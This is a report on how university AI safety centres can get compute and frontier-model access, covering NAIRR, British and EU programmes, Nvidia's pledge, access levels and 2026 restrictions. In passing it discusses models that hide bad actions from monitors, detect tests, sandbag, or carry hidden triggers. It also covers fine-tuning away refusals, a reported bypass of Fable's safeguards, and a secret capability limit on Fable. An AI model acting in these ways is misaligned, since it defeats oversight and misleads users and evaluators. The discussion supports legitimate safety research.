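One attempt per problem also gives an imprecise score. Two of 68 is 3 per cent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. In further attempts, Astra solved two more problems, each once in three tries, so a single attempt would usually have missed them. Three attempts at every problem would raise the limit to $61,200 per model. Epoch's further attempts brought its total spending above $220,000.

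In the 2024 survey, 85 per cent of academics had no cloud budget, so most could not have paid for even one such run, though some may have had API credits (prepaid use of a company's models), which the survey did not ask about. At $20,400, a run cost slightly more than an A100 did in 2024, and it would leave the centre with results but no hardware. The centre would also have to pay again to test each new model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October 2026. Testers will have to drop those problems once the solutions enter training data.

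FrontierMath Erdős tests mathematics, but long safety tests cost money in the same way. They can need even more runs because the behaviour being tested for may be rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent needs about 300 runs without misbehaviour. Those runs would cost about $550 at the average in Kapoor and Stroebl's tests, just under $2 a run, and $90,000 at $300 a run.

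A small budget can also distort the result. METR (2026) explains that evaluators sometimes report a score at a level of spending high enough that the model has stopped improving, but that this score has no clear meaning if the model keeps improving as spending rises. A poorly funded centre may therefore judge a model harmless because the money ran out before the model stopped improving. Testing also takes time. Running 68 attempts of 72 hours each, one after another, would take 204 days.

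*EarlyEval* reduces the computing power needed to test an agent by predicting from its first steps whether it will succeed, so that the tester can stop the run early. On three benchmarks, this saved many steps and left success rates and rankings largely unchanged. The method suits comparisons of ability but is riskier for safety tests, because an agent may do something harmful late in a run that began normally.

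A centre can also wait, since the cost of running a given capability tends to fall soon after it first appears. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, makes this point but warns against relying on it. The lower price also gives more people access to the capability, so testing has to happen early, while it is still expensive, to give warning. The talk estimates that thorough and timely testing costs perhaps millions of dollars a year, which is more than most university centres can afford.

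### Whether small-model results carry over

Scarce computing power can make researchers more inventive, but it also stops some research. Allen and Taufer say that academics have often turned limited resources into ideas that later worked at scale, and the Pythia calculation shows how much waste careful work can remove. As an example of the harm, Khandelwal and colleagues describe CLIP, a model that links images and text. Researchers credited its success largely to one feature of its training until controlled experiments three years later showed that the feature mattered less than they had thought. If more groups had been able to train models, they might have found this sooner. Khandelwal and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which the gains from several efficient methods vanished once every method had the same compute budget.

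Hao and colleagues found that papers with more compute tended to have more citations, but *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-processing papers, cautions that compute does not guarantee impact. Neither result shows whether a safety experiment that uses little compute gives the right answer about a model that needs much more.

How much computing power a study needs depends on its question. Research on benchmarks carries over best from small models to larger ones. If a benchmark marks correct answers as wrong, or its questions have leaked into training data, the flaw is in the benchmark, and a small model can help expose it.

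Experiments on small models can also show that a kind of failure is possible. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared in models that a university could run as well as in a leading commercial one. But the rate of failure may be much higher or lower in one model than in another, so a centre should not quote a rate measured in a small model as an estimate for frontier models.

A small model's failure at a dangerous task is no evidence that a frontier model would fail. In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved two benchmark problems in all ten of its attempts, while four other leading models tried each problem once and failed. If models so close in ability can differ this much, tests on a model that fits on four GPUs cannot rule out a capability at the frontier.

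Nobody can yet say in general whether safeguards that work on weaker models will work on stronger ones. A monitor may catch every bad action by a weak model because the model hides them badly, but it might miss those of a stronger model. Training that removes a bad behavior from a weak model might also fail on a stronger one that can detect tests and behave well only during them. Some small models may be unable to hide bad actions or detect tests, and experiments on them can't show whether a safeguard works against models that can.

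A centre can reduce this uncertainty by repeating an experiment on models of several sizes. If it needs to control the training data, it can use the Pythia calculations to estimate the computing time. Training the versions with 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters would take about 52 days in total on eight A100s, and adding the 6.9 billion version would take another 77. If a safeguard weakens steadily as the models grow, that result is worth publishing as a warning. It is encouraging if the safeguard holds at every size, but frontier models are far larger than any in the series, and a new ability in them could still defeat it.

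## Obtaining public or donated computing power

A centre that needs more compute than its university owns can apply to a public programme, accept a company's gift or share machines with other universities. The organisation that accepts the application often owns none of the machines, so the centre has to find out who owns them before it can use the withdrawal test.

### The American programme

The American programme NAIRR offers researchers compute, data and models supplied by government agencies and companies. It started with a task force appointed by Congress, according to the Computing Research Association's post *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The first text of a bill to make NAIRR permanent dates the task force's plan to 24 January 2023 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). President Biden then ordered a pilot. President Trump later revoked the order,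 but FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* cites an official who confirmed in 2025 that the pilot was still running.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot in January 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. Partners contribute compute, data, models, software licences and expertise instead of cash.

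Researchers access these contributions through a central website. The pilot served more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the total at about 900 after two and a half years, so the average number added each month nearly doubled, from about 22 to about 42. NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

Neither announcement gives the number of safety projects or how much compute a typical project received. One of NAIRR's four official goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust". The others are faster discovery, a larger AI workforce and wider use of AI resources, so safety researchers compete with biologists and materials scientists for the same machines. An applicant can ask how many GPU-days an allocation provides and compare that with what the study needs. An experiment with six training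 runs of Pythia-1B, for example, needs between 432 and 984 GPU-days on A100s.

If NAIRR gives a centre credits for a company's cloud, the centre still depends on that company, which can end its contribution and leave NSF to look for a replacement. A centre that uses a federally owned supercomputer through the same website depends on the government instead. In a withdrawal test, a centre should therefore record who contributed each allocation, because "NAIRR" could refer to either case. Some contributors are also companies that safety researchers study. A team that tests OpenAI's models on credits OpenAI gave to NAIRR is hardly more independent than one that got the credits from OpenAI directly.

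### What the operations centre adds

In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR. The Texas Advanced Computing Center is its partner. Together they will build a single national website, coordinate the contributors, train and support users, and gradually take over work from the pilot.

The award averages $7 million a year. At the Amazon price that Khandelwal and colleagues found, that would rent about 430 A100s for a year, but NSF's call for bids ruled out spending the money on computing power for researchers' projects, which is what most applicants want. The operations centre can't use the award to buy or run the hardware that does researchers' work, to carry out research itself, or to hold competitions that select and fund new resources. It may run only supporting equipment.

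The money may still be well spent. Universities lack engineers as well as GPUs, and a small college with neither could gain a lot from good user support. But the supply of compute depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. If the number of users keeps growing faster than those contributions, each project will get less.

NSF will review the operations centre after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years. Funding depends throughout on performance, the money available and NAIRR's priorities, which follow the government's. Ashley Atkins, the San Diego centre's deputy director, told Bruch that the work is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A project that uses AI to find new materials fits this aim easily, while one that looks for dangerous behaviour in commercial models has to rely on the goal about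 interpretability, security and trust.

Government Executive reports that from April 2025 NSF cancelled many research grants that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, including some for deepfake detection. The pilot itself has so far continued, despite the revocation of the order and its own planned end in January 2026. A centre can therefore keep its GPU allocation but lose the grant that pays the researcher who was going to use it.

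### What the CREATE AI Act would change

NAIRR has no law of its own. Two bills in Congress, both called the CREATE AI Act, would give it one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. A bipartisan group of four senators introduced S. 4441 in April 2026.

The House Science Committee changed the text of the House bill. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) agrees with the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) on most points, but the two differ on when NAIRR must exist and who runs it.

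| | House bill, June 2026 text | Senate bill, April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| When NSF must set up NAIRR | If its director judges the pilot successful | Within a year of the law passing |
| Who governs it | NSF's director, who may choose an outside body to operate it | An office inside NSF, which may delegate tasks to outside bodies |
| Who can use it | US-based researchers, educators and students at universities and non-profits, plus federal staff and some small firms | Much the same, plus staff of Congress and the courts |
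| What users pay | Possible fees, with a free tier | Possible fees, with a free tier |
| Money authorised | None | None |
| Share reserved for safety research | None | None |

The House condition is probably easy to meet, since NSF has already praised the pilot's "rapid success and growth". A law would mainly protect NAIRR from a later director or president who wanted to close it.

Passing a law would not guarantee that NAIRR has anything to offer. Congress normally authorises a sum for a programme and later appropriates the money, which may be less. Neither NAIRR bill authorises any money. On the day the House committee approved H.R. 2385, it also approved an AI education bill, H.R. 5351, which authorises $1,055 million a year from 2027 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Under both NAIRR bills, the size of the free tier would depend on available funds, so it could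 be very small in a year with little funding.

Senator Cory Booker, one of the sponsors, said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that the bill would keep a few large companies from being the only ones to shape AI research. The text only partly supports this claim. Both bills let NAIRR accept in-kind contributions from non-governmental bodies, and the House version directs NSF to seek partners in industry. Companies would therefore remain suppliers, and neither bill protects researchers if a company withdraws its contribution after an unwelcome finding.

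Safety is a minor part of both. The official purposes are AI research and workforce skills, and the House bill adds research capacity. It also requires training for new users on the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems, and calls for NSF to review NAIRR's resources for safety concerns. A safety centre would have to apply on the same terms as other applicants.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB2385*. AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists only the introduction of the Senate bill. Unanimous support in committee is a weak predictor of enactment, because an earlier version also got through a Senate committee and never became law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI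 bills approved that summer, including H.R. 2385, had reached the House floor. Obernolte thought Congress could combine them for a vote in December.

By then, the two bills had little time left to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027 in the midterm elections. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters would have to introduce these two again. A centre budgeting in December 2026 should plan around NAIRR in its current form and treat anything the Act provides as extra.

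### Programmes in other countries and in American states

Britain's AI Research Resource consists of publicly funded supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, and the University of Cambridge runs a smaller machine called Dawn. In 2023 the government promised priority on these machines to its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. This reserves capacity for a government body's safety work, so a university safety group can use the machines only if it works with UK AISI or wins time in an ordinary competition.

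A university may have to compete with companies for time on a public supercomputer. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes four start-ups that use Isambard-AI, including Cosine, which is training a large coding model for banks and national security customers. Cosine's chief executive said the project would be impossible without the machine. Public ownership lets the government decide whether a machine stays on, but the government may still favour start-ups over safety researchers when it allocates time.

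The European Union's "AI factories", which combine publicly funded supercomputers with technical support, have the same double purpose. The EU had chosen 19 by October 2025. Researchers can apply, but the main intended users are start-ups and small businesses. Canada's 2024 plan divides C$2 billion between public supercomputers, commercial data centres and help for smaller firms that need to buy compute.

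American states have started programmes too. Empire AI, a consortium of public and private universities in New York, has more than $400 million in state and private money and keeps its machines at the University at Buffalo. Only researchers at member universities can apply to use them. California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, calls for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, with safe AI among its purposes, and to report by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only when the legislature provides money. NSF also plans state and regional hubs, which would pool money from research institutions, governments, industry and philanthropy.

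Eligibility matters more to a new centre than a programme's total capacity, because a team that cannot apply for time on a machine cannot use it, however large it is. A modest machine may be enough if the team's university helps to govern it. New York's model is attractive because the member universities share control, so no single company can close the machine, though the state can still cut its budget.

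### Nvidia's pledge to British safety researchers

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the GPUs used for AI, pledged compute worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that Britain has no major AI developer and hopes to lead in evaluating AI risks instead. Nvidia says most of the compute will go to the wider community of British safety and security researchers. The rest will support Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD (led by Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London).

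The yearly share is $50 million. A rental price converts it into GPUs running all year:

GPUs = yearly value ÷ (price per GPU-hour × 8,760 hours)

At Khandelwal and colleagues' Amazon price of about $1.86 per GPU-hour, the pledge would pay for roughly 3,100 A100s. Two H100s did slightly more work than four A100s in their timings, so the pledge is worth about 1,500 H100s, a little over a quarter of the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

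This estimate is rough because the price dates from 2024 and assumes a five-year reservation, and British providers may charge more or less. Nvidia also set the value of its gift, and the announcement does not give the hourly price behind that figure.

This is a lot of compute for academics. About 770 researchers could each use four A100s all year, while the typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs only for days at a time. The same A100s could instead train all five Pythia models about a thousand times a year at the fastest projected speed, enough for many careful experiments on how training data affects model behaviour.

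Meta's announced 350,000 H100s would outnumber the pledge's 1,500 by more than 200 to one. City AM's *Nvidia bets £11bn on UK AI with GPU deal* describes a 2025 plan to install 120,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips in Britain, and calls this Europe's largest GPU cluster, although the chips would be spread over several data centres. Even if each of the pledge's older A100s counted as equal to a Blackwell Ultra, the pledge would amount to less than 3 per cent of that plan. British researchers could not train a frontier model with the pledged GPUs, and GPU time does not give them access to closed models.

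Nvidia will pay for access through its British cloud partners, but it has not yet agreed the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms. The announcement does not explain who will choose the projects. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, found that Imperial had given no details of which departments or projects would benefit. In its press release, Nvidia lists the value, timing and delivery of the compute among its "forward-looking statements" and warns investors that the outcome may differ materially.

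A pledge in this form also depends on who runs the company when the contracts are signed. Lau and colleagues recount that Jensen Huang, the chief executive who announced the pledge, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. A centre should not hire staff to use this compute until it has a signed allocation.

Nvidia has also influenced the research agenda. The compute is for work on agents, with programmes on secure agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats. These are useful subjects, but a team that would have studied, say, emotional dependence on chatbots now has a reason to study agents instead. Some of the research will use OpenShell, Nvidia's own software for running agents securely, so researchers may find faults in their donor's product.

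### How each supply fails

Universities usually get some warning before they lose public computing power. Governments cut budgets, change eligibility rules or decline to renew allocations, and they tend to make these decisions at a known point in the year. Applicants who know which subjects officials favour may also drop other subjects before applying, and nobody would see the studies lost this way.

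A company that donates credits can often stop them at short notice. When the donor also built the model under study, a researcher who needs a renewal has a reason to soften a finding. Compute from a different company removes that conflict of interest, though the team may still need the developer's permission to use the model.

Nvidia is a supplier of this second kind for most studies, because it gains little if one developer's model looks safer than another's. It has a much larger stake in research on computing hardware. Lau and colleagues report that Congress was considering tighter controls on chip exports, and that Nvidia had begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A policy team that used Nvidia's gift to study whether governments should track every advanced chip would be examining its donor's main business. That team should get its compute elsewhere,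 even if the rest of the centre accepts the gift.

A centre can limit the damage from any withdrawal by planning experiments that give usable results even if cut short. In the experiment that trains two versions of Pythia-1B three times each, a run takes 18 days, so 30 days' notice would allow only one more complete run. Alternating the versions would give the team a complete pair every 36 days, whereas training the first version three times before starting the second would leave it with nothing to compare if the withdrawal came halfway. Results from fewer pairs would be less certain than planned, but the team could still publish them.

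The agreement with the supplier should set a notice period for ending access that is longer than the longest planned experiment. It should give the supplier no right to choose projects or to review papers before publication. The centre should also keep its own copies of model weights, code and results, and avoid software that runs on only one company's cloud. A company may have good reasons to refuse these terms, such as uncertainty about its capacity, but the centre should then use the compute only for work that is not essential.

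Every centre should own some hardware if it can. A machine with four A100s would cost most centres a small part of their budget and could repeat one Pythia-1B training run within six weeks. A centre could use donated GPUs to search widely for an effect, then confirm the most important result on its own machine. If the donor withdrew support after an unwelcome finding, the centre could still check and defend that finding.

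### A cooperative owned by universities

Universities could also supply each other with computing power. Schneider's *An inference cooperative for academic AI* proposes a non-profit cooperative that would run AI models for its member universities. Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, costs far less than training a leading model from scratch. The members would elect the board, which would hire managers to run the service at cost. Members of OCLC, a library cooperative, similarly elect some of its board.

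The cooperative would offer a range of open-weight models. At first it would rent servers from a commercial cloud company, so that its costs grew with use. Once demand was predictable, it could buy its own data centres or link machines its members already own. Each campus would choose which models to offer and what standing instructions to give them. Schneider later added student seats on the board, after readers pointed out that the first version gave students too little say.

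He designed it mainly for teaching and everyday academic work, as an alternative to university contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety centre could also use it to run large numbers of tests on open-weight models without a company's permission and, if the board allowed white-box access, to examine the models' internal activity on shared machines. Members would have a say in any decision to restrict the centre's work. During the rented stage, however, the cloud company could cut off every member at once.

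The cooperative could also produce records of how people use AI in practice, which university researchers badly lack. Schneider suggests that researchers at member universities could apply for access to anonymised conversations, perhaps for a fee. A team could then follow students over several years to study how they come to rely on AI, and match changes in their behaviour to changes in the model. The results might not apply to the general public or to companion apps such as Character.AI, because the users would be students and staff and the models would be different.

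This plan conflicts with another of his aims. He notes that a cooperative could run models so that even its own administrators could not read users' conversations, and that this may be the better choice. It would then have no conversations to share with researchers. Charging researchers for data would worsen the conflict, because the cooperative would earn more by keeping more conversations. A separate research service that users choose to join would avoid most of this conflict but would bring back the problem that volunteers may differ from everyone else.

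The service's cost is uncertain. Schneider thinks it could cost the same as or less than what universities pay under recent deals with AI companies, but he had AI tools produce the financial projections and admits he cannot fully vouch for them. A trial with a few universities on rented servers would give better figures at little risk.

Liability may be a bigger obstacle. Chatbots make factual errors and flatter their users, and some have encouraged suicide. A university that buys a chatbot can share the legal blame with the seller, but members of a cooperative would be liable for their own service. Schneider considers limiting the service to approved uses, much as ethics boards approve experiments. That would suit researchers better than students, who want to ask a quick question without filling in a form. The cooperative would also give safety researchers a new conflict of interest, because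 their university would partly own the system they were testing. They would need the same freedom to publish unwelcome findings about the cooperative as about any company.

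## Obtaining access to frontier models

Compute lets a centre run its own experiments, but most frontier models stay on their developers' servers, so the developer decides who may use a model, how closely they may examine it and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: use of the model, information about it and time to test it. Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be very hard to find through black-box access, even with the full training data.

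### What each form of access can establish

An ordinary account is the easiest form of access to get. A researcher who uses a chatbot through its public website sees the same product as everyone else, with the company's filters and standing instructions in place. This suits studies of what users encounter, such as flattery, persuasion or poor medical advice. It is a bad way to find out what the model can do. If the chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill, has learned to refuse or never received the request because a filter blocked it. Companies also limit how many requests an account can make, so the researcher may not get enough answers for a statistical test.

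With access to the programming interface (API), a researcher can write a program that puts the same question to the model thousands of times, and can choose the standing instructions and often the model version. This lets the researcher measure how often the model fails rather than report single examples. But this is still black-box access, and no number of requests can cover everything a user might type. Companies also retire old versions, after which nobody can repeat the study. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same version important for independent replication.

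Some APIs have also returned log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word or word fragment. These can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering a question with one particular dangerous word. A researcher who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that word once. If the API reports probabilities that low, one request is enough. For a longer answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of successive words:

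P(answer) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × …

Researchers can use the probabilities a model assigns to tokens to calculate the chance of a particular answer, but only if they can write out that answer in advance. They therefore cannot use this method to calculate the chance that an agent will find some way to break into a computer. Companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders have used them to work out details of a model's design.

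Fine-tuning shows how a model could behave if someone retrained it. Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to find emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to undo a model's training to refuse, which gives them a better idea of the most harm it could do. They still can't see what has changed inside the model, and the company may screen their training examples. Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities and unfiltered fine-tuning as "grey-box" access, between black-box and white-box.

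A developer can also give testers a version with fewer safeguards. The developer may switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" model that hasn't been trained to refuse. Testers can then tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. They learn more if they can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, because this may reveal that the model knew the answer and withheld it. Testing a helpful-only model doesn't measure how well the public version resists misuse, so a study of safeguards needs both versions. Developers worry that a malicious tester could use the unrestricted model for a real attack.

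With white-box access, researchers can alter a model's internal activity as it answers and watch what changes. They can also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour in open-weight models, but that outside evaluators had not tried them on closed models by January 2026. Researchers could run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers or work on its premises, so that the weights stay with the company and are harder to steal.

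Even white-box access doesn't show how a model was trained. Charnock and colleagues found that no frontier company appeared to have told evaluators much about its training data beyond which topics were included or left out.

### Testing before release and inside the company

Only testing before release can affect the developer's decision to release, but the time for it is short. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and no more than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer testing may delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during testing that the results no longer apply. A one-week test would be especially awkward for a university, because its researchers also teach and its doctoral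 students cannot set aside their theses at a few days' notice.

The public may not learn that a test took place. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

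The taxonomy does not cover records of real use, which a study of chatbot dependence needs. Its heading "deployment configurations" refers to a product's tools and settings, so even the deepest access Charnock and colleagues describe would not include users' conversations.

An evaluator embedded in a company may see more than any other outsider. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four groups it would admit as embedded evaluators, none of which is a university. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may receive saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. They can also talk to the engineers responsible.

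Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training. This may be the first time outsiders have made serious use of white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

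These evaluators may understand their own part of the company well but know little about the rest. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. OpenAI gave two reasons for the programme: public reporting by independent assessors helps people judge how laboratories manage risk, and the company had promised independent assessments under the White House accord of September 2026. The companies that signed the accord later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired by the company it audits has an obvious conflict of interest, which a law requiring audits would not by itself remove.

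Universities are probably absent because embedded work favours organisations with permanent technical staff who can start quickly and handle confidential information. A professor could join one of these teams, but would then depend on both the evaluator and OpenAI. Given the disputes over publication that Kalkar and colleagues describe, the professor's university should ask whether OpenAI can delay or edit the findings before it agrees.

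### Access Levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock and colleagues combine their three parts into Access Levels, abbreviated AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, chain of thought and filters that testers can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Adds internal activity, custom training methods and direct access to the filters |
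| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, general statements about the company's own tests | Adds a detailed account of how the company tested | Adds the detailed contents of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Exceptional gains, or a release that depends on the results |
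| Matching term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The EU Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under European AI law. Signing is voluntary, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term exactly. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The last row of the table uses terms from the Code, which Charnock and colleagues matched to Access Levels. They warn that the Code is open to interpretation and that a company could follow "best practice" without complying.

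An evaluator who gets a week with the ordinary model, with no chain of thought and no way to turn off the filters, does not have even AL1 access. A centre should therefore ask a developer that offers "best practice" access exactly what it will provide. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies could offer AL2 now, because existing technical and legal safeguards can handle most of the security risk. They relied on public documents, so they may have missed access that companies gave privately.

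The levels can also improve how universities report their work. A team could report that it had black-box access to a released model for ten days, with filters on and no information beyond the system card. Readers would then know how much weight to give a failure to find anything dangerous. But a company can satisfy every level without inviting a university, because the levels describe what an evaluator gets and the company still chooses the evaluator.

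### Terms of service and safe harbours

A researcher with a paid account must also follow the company's terms of service. These typically forbid users to bypass safeguards or generate dangerous material, and red-teaming often involves both. The company may not be able to tell a researcher testing a filter from a criminal trying to get past it, and may suspend either account. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. The threat of suspension alone can stop a study. A doctoral student who needs the account for a thesis has good reason to avoid the tests most likely to annoy the company.

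*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour would protect these researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company has to know which accounts belong to genuine researchers. The paper suggested that companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or offer suspended researchers an independent appeal.

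Companies have since adopted narrower schemes. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered rewards to selected outsiders who could defeat particular safeguards. OpenAI's scheme for biological risks required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their findings, which is a poor fit for universities, whose researchers need to publish. These schemes give little help to researchers who want to test something the company has not asked about.

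A centre should check what a company's promise not to penalise researchers leaves out. Some promises cover lawsuits but not account suspensions, and some cover research on software security flaws but not on harmful answers from the model. The centre can ask for written permission before a risky test and run it from a separate account, so that a suspension does not stop its other work. If the company refuses permission, the centre can publish the refusal.

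### How access tightened in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it believed the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities could lead to more large-scale cyberattacks. It gave access to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other unnamed organisations. Politico asked officials at eight European national cybersecurity agencies about the model. Only Germany's agency had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

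UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company's announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder attributes this access to the institute's technical staff of more than 100, its recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its relationships with developers. The institute had no legal right to the model. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the institute's work with developers as voluntary, although it had tested more than 30 models by then.

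On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability with safeguards for public use. Its 319-page system card disclosed that Fable would give weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without telling the user. When Fable's safeguards detected a risky request about biology or cybersecurity, they passed it to a less powerful model and told the user. Anthropic said the hidden limit would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms.

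Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics who called the limit secret sabotage, and others who suspected Anthropic of holding back competitors while using its best model for its own research. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible, but it kept the limit in place.

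The hidden version would have been a serious problem for safety research despite the small share of traffic, because the affected requests were all on one subject. A team measuring how well Fable could automate AI research might have hit the limit on most of its tasks, and would then have reported that the model was less capable than it was. With a visible limit, the team knows which results to discard, but it still can't measure that ability.

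Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, writes in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he lost more trust over the concealment than he would have over an open restriction. He wanted Anthropic to set up a programme to verify academics and non-profit researchers and give them access without these safeguards. One reader of his post complained that Fable had flagged a question about an obscure machine-learning paper from 2012. Anthropic had warned that its safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

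On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards, offered to trusted organisations. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A speaker in the House of Lords said the company had less than 90 minutes to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, saying it could not otherwise comply.

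The government cited national security. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards that let users access its cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic replied that probably no developer could yet make a model impossible to trick, and that Fable's safeguards were much stronger than those of any earlier model. But Anthropic had itself judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly, so the government would have had a reasonable case if Fable's safeguards were easy to get around.

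Two academics warned that the order could backfire. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*) that officials had used export law to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the model. He said that leaving allies' banks and infrastructure less protected would also harm American security. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey called the order a "very blunt instrument" that would push other countries towards Chinese models. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and offered officials earlier access to new models.

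Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. The institute was still able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

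Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had earlier received access to Astra, so the claim about past policy is hard to accept unless American officials had finished testing Astra first. The institute's director nevertheless told MPs that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

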